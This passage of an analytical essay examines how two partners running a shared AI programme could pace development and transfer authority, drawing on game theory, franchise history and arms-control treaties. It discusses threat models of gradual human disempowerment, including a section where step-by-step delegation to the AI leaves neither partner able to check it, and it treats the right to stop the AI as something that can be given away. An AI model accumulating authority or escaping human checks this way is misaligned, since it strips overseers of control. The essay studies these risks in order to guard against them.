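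Tech Trenches gives a more skeptical account. In a filing of 26 October, Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month, before it presented the delay to the public as a safety measure. It also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and two more models on 9 November. A company can sell finished models while it postpones the next one, so these releases do not show that the delay was false, but they do mean that most of its cost will come later, if at all.

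Rivals only partly matched the measures. OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had, but responded to the waiting period with its own proposals. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

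According to Diario TI, Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times reports that the 14-day wait could grow, and presumably it could also shrink. If A and B waited only voluntarily, they would face the commitment problem, so their agreement would have to require the wait, let evaluators see the training dates, and set a penalty that takes effect before the next model is ready.

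## Transferring authority in small steps

A transfer of authority, such as A handing B its spare access keys, can shift power as suddenly as a new model can. So the partners have to pace these transfers as well as development. Authority can pass from one partner to the other, from each partner to the joint programme, or from both partners to the AI.

### What A and B can hand over

Small steps suit authority that the parties can divide finely and take back if something goes wrong.

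| Authority | Can the parties divide it? | Can they take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets of money and computing time | Yes, almost without limit | Yes, apart from what the AI has already used |
| The AI's freedom to act without approval | Yes, by type of decision, spending limit or time between checks | Yes, as long as people can still do the work |
| Fields of action, such as accounting or security | Yes, but a few fields matter much more than the rest | Usually, if the former staff are still there |
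| Votes on the AI's objectives | Yes, but a bare majority may decide everything | Only if the party that gained them agrees |
| Custody of the computers | Yes, one machine at a time | Slowly, and with the holder's cooperation |
| The right to stop the AI | Only by limiting how often and for how long a party may use it | Rarely, since a party that gives it up loses a means of getting it back |
| A full copy of the model | No | No, because nobody can prove that the last copy is gone |

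A and B should start at the top of this table and may never need to reach the bottom.

A small transfer of votes can shift a lot of authority at once. If A's share falls from 51 to 49 per cent, A could lose every decision, while a further fall to 30 per cent might make no difference. The parties can spread this loss out by requiring different majorities for different decisions, for instance 55 per cent to change the budget, 65 per cent to open a new field of action and 80 per cent to change the objectives. As B's share grows, B gains control over one kind of decision at a time.

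### Why careful partners move slowly

Suppose two people each promise to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does too. Whoever pays second will be tempted to keep the money, so neither wants to pay first. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that they pay in many small amounts. Each then risks only one small payment at a time and has a reason to continue, because the other will stop if they don't.

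Small steps do not guarantee that the parties will finish. Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, modelled partners who take turns paying for a project and cannot get their money back. The partners may leave the project unfinished even if completing it would benefit everyone.

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, credit Schelling with perhaps the first version of the idea and work out how fast such partners can increase their cooperation. In their model, two parties can increase their cooperation but never reduce it, so neither has to fear that the other will take back what it has given. But this also limits how they can punish cheating, since each can only withhold what it has not yet given. If both were due to give everything on the first day, they would have nothing left to withhold, and neither would have a reason to keep the agreement.

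For example, A and B each own 100 servers outside the shared AI and would like to move them into it permanently. Each server moved costs its owner $7,200 a year in lost private work and is worth $10,000 a year to the other party. If both moved all their servers, each would be $280,000 a year better off. But each would do even better if only the other party moved its servers.

Lockwood and Thomas derived a formula for the fastest schedule that neither party would want to break. If *c* is the yearly cost to the owner, *v* the yearly value to the partner and *d* the discount factor, each party has moved this share of its servers after *t* years:

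1 − (*c* / *dv*)ᵗ

With *d* at 0.9, as in the earlier worked example, the fraction in brackets is 0.8, so each party moves a fifth of its remaining servers every year.

| Year | Servers each party moves | Total moved by each party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 59.0 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 67.2 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 89.3 |

If A holds back its 20 servers in the first year, it saves $144,000 a year. But B then stops transferring servers too, so A loses its gains from all the later transfers. After discounting, that loss is also exactly $144,000 a year, so A would cheat if the first transfer were any larger. If moving a server cost its owner $9,000 or more, no schedule would work, because the later gains would be too small to keep either side from cheating.

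The steps have to shrink because the parties have less and less left to gain. In many cases the steps will also stop well short of the ideal. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which each further bit of cooperation is a greater burden than the last and the best level for both parties is 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the parties start at 0.4 and never get past 0.8. Close to the ideal, a little more cooperation brings almost no joint gain, but a party still gains appreciably by holding back.

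The parties can also trade authority for money. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, studied a seller who invests for a buyer when no court can enforce payment. If the seller did all the work first, the buyer would keep it without paying, so the seller would do nothing. If the seller works in instalments, the buyer pays for each one to get the next.

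In their numerical example, the ideal investment is 1, and after each instalment there is a 10 per cent chance that the relationship ends for an outside reason. The seller invests 0.20 in the first instalment, reaches a total of 0.49 after five, and never goes above 0.81. But the first instalment alone yields 70 per cent of the possible gain, and the first five yield 91 per cent, because early investment is the most valuable. A and B would therefore lose less than the slow schedule suggests if they transferred the most useful authority first, provided they can risk transferring that much at once.

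Steps do not always have to shrink. Pitchford and Snyder contrast their result with a model of venture capital in which the investor acquires collateral with every payment. This strengthens the investor's position, so later payments can be larger. If A received a machine on neutral ground each time it gave up some authority, it might also accept larger steps later.

### What goes wrong at the last step

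Five equal yearly transfers of 20 servers would be much simpler than a schedule with no final transfer, but if both parties thought the plan through, they would never make the first transfer. In the fifth year, A could save $144,000 a year by keeping its last 20 servers, and B would have no later transfer to withhold in response. B could keep its last servers too. Both therefore expect the fifth transfer to fail, and the same reasoning then applies to the fourth and to each one before it.

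This is why Pitchford and Snyder conclude that the number of instalments must not be both finite and known. Real transfers tend to have a foreseeable end anyway. In the example, the fifteenth transfer would be less than one server. A fixed cost for checking each transfer has the same effect, since the remaining gains eventually fall below the cost of the next check. The parties can foresee when that will happen, so the exchange unravels backwards from that point.

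People seem to be less ruthless than the theory assumes. Pitchford and Snyder point to experiments with the centipede game, in which a pot of money grows as long as two players keep passing it to each other. Theory predicts that the first player will take the money immediately, but people usually keep passing it for several rounds. A little generosity can also save an exchange with a known end. If the seller would hammer in the last nail for free, the buyer doesn't have to pay for it, and the earlier steps can still go ahead. But a company with millions of dollars at stake may be less generous with its last 20 servers.

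A and B could secure the last step with a bond. Each party would deposit money with a neutral bank and lose it if it missed a transfer. Keeping 20 servers permanently saves $144,000 a year, which is worth $1.44 million today, so a slightly larger deposit makes cheating unprofitable in every year, including the fifth. If the parties moved all 100 servers at once, each would need to deposit more than $7.2 million. Splitting the transfer into five steps reduces the bond to a fifth of that, although the steps would have achieved nothing without a bond.

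*Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step* (Samejima, 2020) examines a case in which a party can commit only to the last payment, promising to make it once that payment would complete the project. Samejima finds that the promise benefits the party that makes it, even though it looks generous.

If A and B could guarantee only the last transfer, they would have to make it large. With five equal transfers, A could gain $144,000 a year by cheating in the fourth year and would lose only $50,400 a year by missing the fifth transfer. Transfers of 22, 18, 14, 11 and 35 servers would work, because the 35 guaranteed servers give each party a reason to complete the first four steps. Each party's guarantee must lapse if the other party misses an earlier transfer.

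Alternatively, the parties can avoid the problem by agreeing that no transfer takes effect until all of them are ready. Admati and Perry call this a subscription game, in which partners pledge money but pay only if the pledges cover the whole cost. A and B could each give their access keys to a neutral host, which would activate the new arrangement once it held both sets and would otherwise return them. This works for keys and votes but not for knowledge, since A's engineers cannot unlearn what B has shown them.

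Reversible transfers also make cooperation easier. Lockwood and Thomas found that letting each party withdraw part of its past cooperation allows a cheat to take more, but also allows the victim to punish more severely. In their model, the stronger punishment matters more when the reversible part is small, so the parties can cooperate more. If they are patient enough, they can even cooperate fully from the start. A and B should therefore lend each other computing time rather than give away machines whenever a loan would do.

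### Changing the weights only when someone would leave

Suppose A and B have given the AI an objective that gives each party's interests a certain weight. B then becomes more powerful and asks for more weight. B will eventually leave if A refuses every such request. But if A agrees every time B's position improves slightly, the objective will keep changing, and both parties will spend their time arguing about who is stronger.

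Research on villages without formal insurance suggests a compromise. Households help each other after bad harvests, but nobody can force a family that has had a good year to share. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) works out the most efficient arrangement under these conditions. An earlier version, *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies*, describes it for two households without savings as "a simple updating rule". The households keep their relative shares fixed as long as both prefer to stay in the arrangement. If one would rather leave, they change the shares just enough to make it stay, then keep the new shares until one next wants to leave.

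Assume that A's share of the output equals its weight, that A and B would each lose 0.05 if the agreement broke down, and that neither expects power to change again after a review. A then stays if its weight is at least its power minus 0.05, and B stays if A's weight is at most A's power plus 0.05.

| Review | A's power | Weights for A that keep both parties | A's weight under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
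| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.42 to 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.59 | 0.49 |

At the second review A is a little weaker, but B would still rather stay, so nothing changes. At the third, B would leave unless A gave up 0.03. A's partial recovery at the fourth review does not restore the old weight, because A has no reason to leave at 0.47. Over the whole period the weight moves by 0.05. If it had followed A's power exactly, it would have moved by 0.20, and the parties would have had to agree on four changes instead of two.

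The assumption that power will stay where it is matters. In the earlier five-year schedule, both parties know that A's power will fall from 0.60 to 0.30. If they started A's weight at 0.60 and cut it each year just enough to satisfy B for that year, A would leave at once, because staying would be worth about 0.42 to A and leaving would be worth 0.55. When a change is predictable, the parties have to apply the rule to the value of all future terms. This means giving A extra weight in the early years, as the earlier division of the output did.

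The wording of the objective can also turn a small change in weight into a large change in output. Suppose the AI maximises the sum of both parties' benefits, each multiplied by that party's weight, and an hour of its work is equally valuable to each. It would then spend every hour on the party with the higher weight, so if A's weight fell from 0.51 to 0.49, A would go from getting all of the AI's time to getting none. The parties can avoid this by having the AI count percentage gains, so that doubling A's output matters as much as doubling B's before the weights are applied. (The AI would maximise a weighted sum of logarithms, and A's share of the hours would equal its weight.) A simpler solution is to write shares of working time into the contract.

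Moving the weights only at the last moment also leaves no room for error. Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, distinguish a side's political power, which determines what it gets in peacetime, from its military power, which determines what it could take by force. They find that a mismatch between the two is a key cause of war. In the simplest version of their model, the cost of war is equally likely to be anything from nothing to the whole amount at stake, and the probability of war equals the mismatch. A side entitled to 30 per cent that could win 50 per cent would go to war with 20 per cent probability.

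At the third review, A's weight of 0.47 exceeds its power by 0.05, the largest gap that B's breakdown cost allows. If that cost turned out to be 0.04, B would leave. So the parties should probably adjust slightly earlier than the rule requires, perhaps when the gap reaches 0.03, even though this means a few more changes.

Ligon and colleagues tested their model with data from three Indian villages. It fully explained how households' consumption responded to changes in their income over time, but not how consumption was distributed among households. The rule may therefore be a better guide to when A and B should renegotiate than to what each should have.

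### Evidence from a laboratory and from the right to vote

*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested small steps in a laboratory experiment with a 12-period game. Each person in a group chose whether to contribute a required amount or nothing, and the group succeeded only if everyone contributed. The required amount was high from the start for some groups, jumped from low to high for others, and rose gradually for the rest.

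In the final period, 61.1 per cent of the gradual groups succeeded, compared with 16.7 and 33.3 per cent in the other two treatments. Groups that started low and then faced a jump did much worse than those that went up slowly, so starting low was not enough. When people moved to new groups, those with gradual experience were at first 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute, but this difference faded. Trust built with one partner may not last long with another, which would matter if B replaced its negotiators or A sold its stake.

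This experiment supports only part of the case for small steps. The players needed to believe that the others would contribute, and gradual increases gave them reason to believe it. But nobody in such a game gains by holding back if everyone else contributes, so the experiment doesn't test B's temptation to exploit a stronger position. A good record of cooperation may not solve that problem, because a partner that plans to cheat on a large step has good reason to behave well on the small ones.

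The history of voting rights is a closer parallel to the commitment problem. Britain widened the right to vote in stages, with major reforms in 1832, 1867, 1884, 1918 and 1928. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites did this to avert revolution. Elites could promise to tax themselves and help the poor, but the poor knew that elites could break this promise once the unrest had passed. Giving the poor the vote was more credible because it let them decide on taxes themselves in later years.

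William Jack and Roger Lagunoff modelled the extension of the vote in stages in *Dynamic Enfranchisement* (2006). In each period, the people who already have the vote choose whether to extend it, knowing that the larger electorate will make the next choice. They give up some control if they benefit enough from how the new voters will behave. The vote can spread gradually in this way without anyone planning the whole sequence.

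Like the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, A has leverage now that it will lose later. It should use this leverage to get votes, keys or machines on neutral ground instead of a promise of future output. If B gives A a vote on how to divide the AI's working time, B can no longer change the division alone. But the vote helps A only if somebody can make B obey the result. A government that ignored its voters risked renewed unrest, while B might be able to ignore A's votes for as long as it holds the computers.

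### How small steps can take everything

Because each step is small, a party may never find one worth resisting. Schelling called the deliberate use of this effect salami tactics, because one side takes the whole sausage in thin slices. The victim can often respond only with a drastic threat, such as war or a walkout, which nobody would carry out over a single small step.

Suppose A's power and its weight in the objective are both 0.60, and B keeps asking for another 0.01 of the weight. If A's power stays at 0.60, A can get 0.55 by leaving, because it would lose 0.05 in a breakdown. A will therefore accept five requests and refuse the sixth, so B can take no more than A would lose in a breakdown.

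The danger is much greater if the authority that A gives up is also a source of its power. If every slice lowers both A's weight and its power by 0.01, after 30 slices A has a weight of 0.30 and could get only 0.25 by leaving. At every review, A does better by accepting its current terms than by leaving, and it can lose everything this way. If A had known about all the slices at the start, the test over several years would have failed and A would have left. But B has no reason to announce them and may not have planned them.

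In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that a related danger could arise without scheming or a sudden takeover. People could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many incremental uses of AI. These institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, buy, vote and take part. If AI does more of this, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each company or state that held back from using AI would risk falling behind the others.

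A and B could together transfer authority to the AI in small steps. Each month they might let it approve somewhat larger payments or negotiate with one more supplier, because it does these things faster than their staff. Every step would pass the agreement's tests, which compare only A with B, because neither partner gains power over the other. After a few years, though, neither may be able to run the programme or check what the AI is doing.

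### Limits, vetoes and ways back

The parties can limit the total transferred as well as each step. For instance, without a new agreement, A's weight could fall by no more than 0.03 in a year and 0.10 since the signing. They should measure the total from the signing, because a limit that restarts after each step doesn't limit the total. They also need a single record of all transfers. Otherwise, B could ask for a few votes in January, some computing time in March and a field of action in May, and stay within a separate limit on each.

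Such a limit can't protect A's weight if A's power keeps falling, because B would eventually do better by leaving. A therefore also needs a limit on the pace of development or its own source of power.

A veto gives stronger protection, but the parties should reserve it for the few transfers they could not undo. These might include giving one party a full copy of the model, giving up the right to stop the AI, and changing the limits themselves. The release schedule for new models gave neither party a veto because the declining party could have used it to block every stage. A narrow veto does less damage because A and B can keep working together without these transfers. B may still try to buy A's consent when A is short of money. Requiring a 60-day wait and approval from A's board would make this harder.

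For the other transfers, the parties can agree that authority returns to its previous holder after 12 months unless both renew the transfer. A then gets its authority back without having to start a dispute, unless B persuades it to renew. But if B also holds the computers, it might ignore the expiry date, so a neutral host should control the access rights and change them automatically.

Schelling proposed answering each small violation in a series with a small punishment. If A can respond only by leaving the agreement, B can safely ignore many minor rules. But if B automatically loses a day of computing time for every day it uses authority it doesn't have, A can react to the first violation without risking the agreement. A few early penalties would also show B that A is paying attention.

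The right to take authority back is of little use if the parties' staff can no longer do the work. Every three months, A and B could take one field of action away from the AI for a week and have their own staff handle it. If, for example, the accounts are late and full of mistakes, the parties have already given away more authority than they meant to. They should then train or hire people before letting the AI do anything new on its own.

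## Dividing an agreement into phases, as arms-control treaties do

A and B could combine the release schedule, the limit on pace and the transfers of authority in one agreement and carry it out in phases. States have divided disarmament agreements into phases for decades. In June 2026 Anthropic pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for slowing AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*.

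The table gives the schedules of four such treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons worldwide. The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the tanks, guns and aircraft of NATO and the Soviet bloc. The other two were between the United States and the Soviet Union. START I cut long-range nuclear weapons, and the INF Treaty abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

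| Treaty | Deadlines after entry into force | What each side had to reach | When the parties finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 3, 5, 7 and 10 years | 1, 20, 45 and 100% of its most dangerous chemical weapons destroyed | Russia in 2017 and the United States in 2023, instead of 2007 |
| CFE | 16, 28 and 40 months | 25, 60 and 100% of its required cut in each type of weapon | November 1995, on time, except for Russia in two border areas |
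| START I | 36, 60 and 84 months | At most 2,100, 1,900 and 1,600 missiles and bombers, with 9,150, 7,950 and 6,000 warheads | December 2001, on time |
| INF | 29 months and 3 years | Intermediate-range missiles for at most 200 warheads, then none | By June 1991, on time |

### The parts of a phased treaty

All four treaties set levels that each side had to reach well before the final deadline. The first level can be very low. Under the chemical convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a state had two years to test its first destruction plant and three to destroy 1 per cent of its worst weapons. It could leave 55 per cent for the last three years. According to the annex, the order of destruction should keep every state as secure as before, build confidence early and let states gain experience. The CFE treaty spread the work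 more evenly, with 25 per cent of each cut in the first phase, 35 in the second and 40 in the third.

Negotiators must also choose between equal percentages and equal ceilings. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States nearly 30,000. If both had destroyed 45 per cent on time, Russia would still have held a third more than the United States, though its lead would have shrunk from 10,000 tonnes to 5,500. Equal ceilings make the stronger side give up more. The INF Treaty eliminated 1,846 Soviet missile systems but only 846 American ones, according to the reference article *INF Treaty*. Equal percentages would roughly preserve the balance between A and B, while equal ceilings would shift it, as a fixed cap on capability does.

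A ceiling should also count whatever makes a party powerful. The INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) limits missiles by the number of warheads they carry. A Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads and an American Pershing II carried one, so a ceiling of 200 warheads allowed 66 SS-20s or 200 Pershing IIs.

The most valuable items need their own rule, because each side would like to keep them until last. The INF Treaty barred either side from raising the share of ballistic missiles in its remaining stock. Ballistic missiles arrive within minutes, much faster than cruise missiles. All the deployed Soviet types were ballistic, so in practice the rule stopped the United States from scrapping its cruise missiles first and keeping its ballistic Pershings. In a side letter to START I, the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate 22 launchers of its heavy SS-18 missile every year for seven years, according to PNND's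 *START I Treaty*. The chemical convention was more relaxed, giving states five years to destroy empty shells and less dangerous chemicals and ten years for the most dangerous ones.

Inspectors need a reliable count of weapons before they can measure reductions. During the first 120 days of the CFE treaty, while inspectors checked the declared numbers, each state could destroy weapons at no more than two sites at once. After that, no state could refuse an inspection of its reductions, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists. Under the INF Treaty, each side checked the other's declared sites between the 30th and the 90th day, and could then make 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years. Each side could also station inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

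None of the four treaties made the next phase wait for the inspectors' approval. The deadlines were calendar dates, and a party that suspected cheating could complain to a joint body or, as a last resort, withdraw, which under the INF Treaty required six months' notice.

The chemical convention has the most detailed rules for a state that falls behind. The state had to request an extension at least 180 days before an intermediate deadline and explain how it would catch up, because it still had to reach the next level on time. No extension could take the final deadline past 15 years. But the convention has no automatic penalties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical Weapons Deadlines Extended*.

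### How far the parties kept to the schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention required Russia to destroy only 1 per cent of its stockpile by April 2000, but Russia missed the deadline. *CWC Conference Meets, Extends Deadline for Russia* (Brugger, 2000) reported that the other members moved it to 2002, when Russia was also due to reach 20 per cent. Russia reached 1 per cent in April 2003, after destroying 400 tonnes of mustard gas. By then it had asked to move the final deadline to 2012. In April 2006, nine years after the convention took effect, it had destroyed less than 3 per cent.

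Destruction then sped up, and Russia had destroyed 62 per cent of its chemical weapons by April 2012, the last date the convention allowed, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia May Delay Chemical Weapons Disposal Until 2020* (2013). Horner's *Russia Extends Chemical Arms Timetable* (2015) reports that Russia announced in 2014 that it would finish by the end of 2020. It finished early, on 27 September 2017, according to the OPCW (2017), the organisation that oversees the convention.

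The United States finished even later, destroying its last declared munition on 7 July 2023, more than 11 years after the latest permitted date. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes worldwide (OPCW, 2023).

The delays seem to have had practical causes. Russia was short of money. The United States had fires and unexpected metal contamination at its plants, and people living nearby objected to chemical weapons being burned there. Each country carried on while the other was late, which was probably safe because neither depended on its old chemical weapons for its security. But the totals cover only declared stocks, and *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) notes that Russia and Syria face accusations of keeping secret ones.

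The CFE reductions went much faster. In 1994 Russia reported that it had made 71 per cent of its cuts, against a target of 60, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conventional Forces in Europe*. At the final deadline in November 1995, Clinton announced that the parties had destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment (*Statement on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*, 1995). But the Soviet military had moved 57,300 pieces east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply.

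Russia also kept too many weapons in two border areas in the north and the Caucasus. In 1996 the other parties shrank those areas and gave Russia three more years, until 31 May 1999, to remove a further 97 tanks, 697 armoured personnel carriers and 22 guns, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* (1996). The concession kept Russia in the treaty, but a party that gets new terms after breaking the old ones may well do the same again. Russia withdrew in 2023, and the NATO countries then suspended their participation (Giveh and Kimball, 2023, *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty*).

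The United States and Russia met all the START I ceilings. Many of the limits soon became outdated, according to NTI, but the inspections and data exchanges stayed useful until the treaty ended. The two countries replaced it in 2010.

The INF Treaty also met its deadline, but its later history shows that an agreement can still break down after its last phase. Inspections ended in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, although the ban had no end date. The United States later accused Russia of building a new missile that the treaty banned, and left the treaty in 2019.

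### Two phased bargains that collapsed

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to give up a nuclear programme that could produce plutonium for bombs. In the first phase, it shut down its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and let inspectors monitor them. In return, a consortium led by the United States delivered 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and began building two power reactors less suited to making bombs. Once a significant part of the new reactors was built, but before their key nuclear parts arrived, North Korea would have to let inspectors work out how much plutonium it had already made. Later, as the new reactors were finished, it would send away its spent fuel and dismantle the old plants.

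The bargain collapsed in the first phase. The builders were far behind schedule and poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. Two months later the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium. This was another route to a bomb, and the inspectors at Yongbyon were not there to monitor it. The oil shipments stopped, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

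North Korea had given up about eight years of plutonium production, but it still had the plants and could restart them within months. It also had about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The other side had delivered years of oil, which it could not get back, and had built little more than the reactors' foundations. The schedule left the most dangerous items until the end, so they were still in North Korea when the agreement failed.

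Under the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran first had to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It also had to ship out most of its enriched uranium and fill the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted their main nuclear sanctions only after inspectors confirmed these steps in January 2016. Further steps were due in 2023 and 2025, and some of the limits on Iran would expire over the following years.

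The negotiators judged the deal largely by breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it dropped all the limits. American officials estimated this at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it. (Building a working weapon would take longer.) The extra months were meant to give other countries time to notice, argue about what to do, restore sanctions or, at worst, use force before Iran had the material.

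This deal failed in its second phase, after the steps taken in 2016 and before those due in 2023. The United States withdrew in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. It could reinstall its surplus centrifuges because it had put them in storage, and the United States could restore sanctions by decree. In early 2023, an American official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

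One of President Trump's complaints was that the limits would expire and leave Iran free to enrich as much as it liked. This resembles the commitment problem, since the United States left before the shift it feared. However, he also objected to Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, and the government that had negotiated the deal had lost office, so the deal might have failed even with permanent limits.

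### How much of the success was due to the phases

Six cases are too few to show whether phases help agreements last, and all six are well-known agreements that the parties signed. Nobody can say how the same countries would have fared under a treaty with a single deadline.

An agreement may also need phases because the work takes a long time. No country could have burned 40,000 tonnes of nerve and mustard agents in a month, so the Chemical Weapons Convention would have needed a long timetable even between close allies.

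The parties may also have trusted each other before they agreed on phases. Talks on conventional forces produced no result from 1973 to 1987, according to the reference article *CFE Treaty*, which attributes the eventual treaty mainly to Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy reforms. By the time the cuts began, the Soviet Union had broken up. Russia was not trying to keep an army big enough to invade Western Europe, so the CFE schedule hardly tested whether phases can restrain a party that wants to cheat.

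Among the six cases, the treaties with fixed dates reached the end of their schedules, while the two bargains that tied one side's steps to the other's collapsed. This does not mean that such conditions are harmful, because negotiators probably insist on them when they trust each other least, and agreements made with little trust are more likely to fail anyway.

The record shows that phases make trouble visible early. Russia missed its 1 per cent target seven years before the final deadline, which made it clear to everyone that the schedule was unrealistic. The record also shows that an agreement can survive very long delays if nobody gains power from them. But phases cannot hold an agreement together on their own, since both bargains with conditions failed.

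*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) models two states that divide both a territory and the military resources that decide who would win a war. In the model, if the states can bargain over both, they never fight, however large or fast the expected shift in power. The rising state hands over some of its military resources today, so the declining state no longer has to rely on a promise. Chadefaux cites the INF Treaty as an example. He finds that bargaining can still fail if one state cares more about the future than the other, or if third parties or domestic politics interfere.

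In the basic model, military resources are good only for fighting, but an AI programme's computers also produce everything the parties want. B therefore can't simply give them up, but it can share control of them.

### A phase table for A and B

In an illustrative example, A's power starts at 0.60, and B's progress would lower it by 0.06 a year. To offset part of this, A and B move their computers in phases to neutral ground, where nobody can start them without keys from both. Each year's move raises A's power by 0.04, because B can take less if it breaks the agreement.

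| Phase | Ends after | Share of each party's computers under joint keys | What the evaluators confirm before the next phase | A's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 4 months | 0% | The computers, models and access rights they find match both declarations | 0.60 |
| Trial | 6 months | 5% | Neither party can start the computers alone | 0.60 |
| First move | 12 months | 35% | Records explain all large training runs since the signing | 0.58 |
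| Second move | 24 months | 70% | A's backup copy has run for a month without B's help | 0.56 |
| Third move | 36 months | 100% | No equipment that could run the shared AI remains outside | 0.54 |

A's power now falls by 0.06 instead of 0.18 over three years. If it then stays at 0.54, A and B can agree on a single division of the output and never change it. With breakdown costs of 0.05 each, as in the worked example, any fixed share for A between 55 and 59 per cent keeps both parties in the agreement throughout.

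If A gets 56 per cent of the output each year, B gets 44 per cent, which has a total value to B of 0.44. The earlier five-year schedule was worth 0.446 to B, so B loses only 0.006 by sharing control, and it avoids five years of receiving just 8 per cent of the output.

B has to hand over computers and introduce new models at the same pace. If B handed over the first 35 per cent but its next model failed, A's power would rise to 0.64. A could then get 0.59 by leaving, so a share of 56 per cent would no longer keep it in the agreement. If B used two years of new models but handed over no computers, A's power would fall to 0.48 and B would want to renegotiate the division. Each new model should therefore start work only when the computers for that phase are in place, and if the model is late, the next transfer of computers should wait.

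The dates should be fixed, as in the treaties, but with a check before each phase and 60 days' grace, as in the release schedule. If a party is still late after that, the evaluators should decide whether it can't comply or won't. A party that can't, for example because its cooling system is broken, gets a new date, and meanwhile neither party uses the next model. A party that refuses pays the bond that secures its last transfer, and A or B can start the backup copy. The missing computers should not all be added to the next phase, because Russia missed both its 1 per cent and its 20 per cent deadlines when they fell due together.

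The inspections should last as long as the limits do, since the parties will need them at least as much after the third move as before it.

A and B can also use breakout time, which for them would be how long B needs, once it stops complying, to become too strong for A to respond. Suppose evaluators would take 20 days to notice the violation, an arbitrator 10 days to rule, and A 30 days to start its backup copy. If B needs only 45 days, A would be 15 days too late. Keeping the backup copy ready to start in 5 days would cut A's total response time to 35 days, which is soon enough.

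A waiting period between models does not lengthen the breakout time, because a party that is breaking out will ignore it. The Iran deal lengthened the breakout time by removing uranium and centrifuges. A and B would similarly have to rely on things B cannot change at will, such as computers that are kept elsewhere and will not start without A's key.

### Where the comparison with missiles fails

A missile is large, and its owner can't duplicate it overnight. The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each ask the other to open the roofs at a base for mobile long-range missiles and display the missiles to satellites within six hours. This right lasted until the two countries had a treaty on long-range weapons, and for at most three years. Nobody can prove that the last copy of a model is gone, so A and B cannot build a phase around destroying models.

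Even the INF Treaty's missile counts overstate what was destroyed, because the owner could remove and keep the nuclear warhead device and guidance parts before a missile was crushed or burned. This was acceptable because a warhead needs a missile to carry it. If B deleted a model, however, it would still have the data, the code and the engineers who know how to train another, probably more quickly than the first.

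Progress in weapons is also easier to see than progress in AI. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty*, a new type of missile counted as carrying at least as many warheads as it had released in a flight test. A state that wanted a reliable missile had to test it, and others could watch the test from a distance. B can train and test a model indoors, on the same machines it uses for accounting, and can teach it to hide its abilities. A better training method might be known to only one engineer for weeks. Scientific American reported that Anthropic wanted a credible way for companies to show they had slowed down, but did not answer questions about how this would work.

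The treaties also dealt with stocks of weapons that changed slowly. The first CFE phase lasted 16 months. With a 75-day wait, B would need 105 days for each generation and could finish four new models in a phase that long, so a ceiling on capability could be out of date before the first inspection.

Finally, chemical weapons were expensive to store and nobody needed them for ordinary work. But A and B both want their AI to get better, and every idle computer costs them money, so they will be tempted to exceed a limit even if neither means to harm the other.

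The comparison works best for computers. Evaluators can count large data centres, measure their electricity use and watch deliveries at the gate, much as inspectors watched the missile plants. START I counted a deployed launcher as containing a missile even after its owner had taken the missile out. A and B could likewise count every computer that could take part in a large training run, whatever it is doing that day. The count should include machines that either party owns or rents anywhere in the world. Otherwise, B could move its computers outside the area being counted, as the Soviet army did with its tanks.

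## Counting the cost of delay and deciding who pays it

Every idle computer costs A and B money, and every month they wait delays something that they or their customers want. Pacing is worthwhile only if it prevents a bigger loss than it causes.

### A break-even rule

Delay pays for itself if the fall in the chance of a breakdown, times the share of value that a breakdown destroys, exceeds the share of value lost by waiting. If *f* is the fall in the chance, *D* the share destroyed and *t* the number of years for which all benefits wait, the rule is:

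*f* × *D* > 1 − *d*ᵗ

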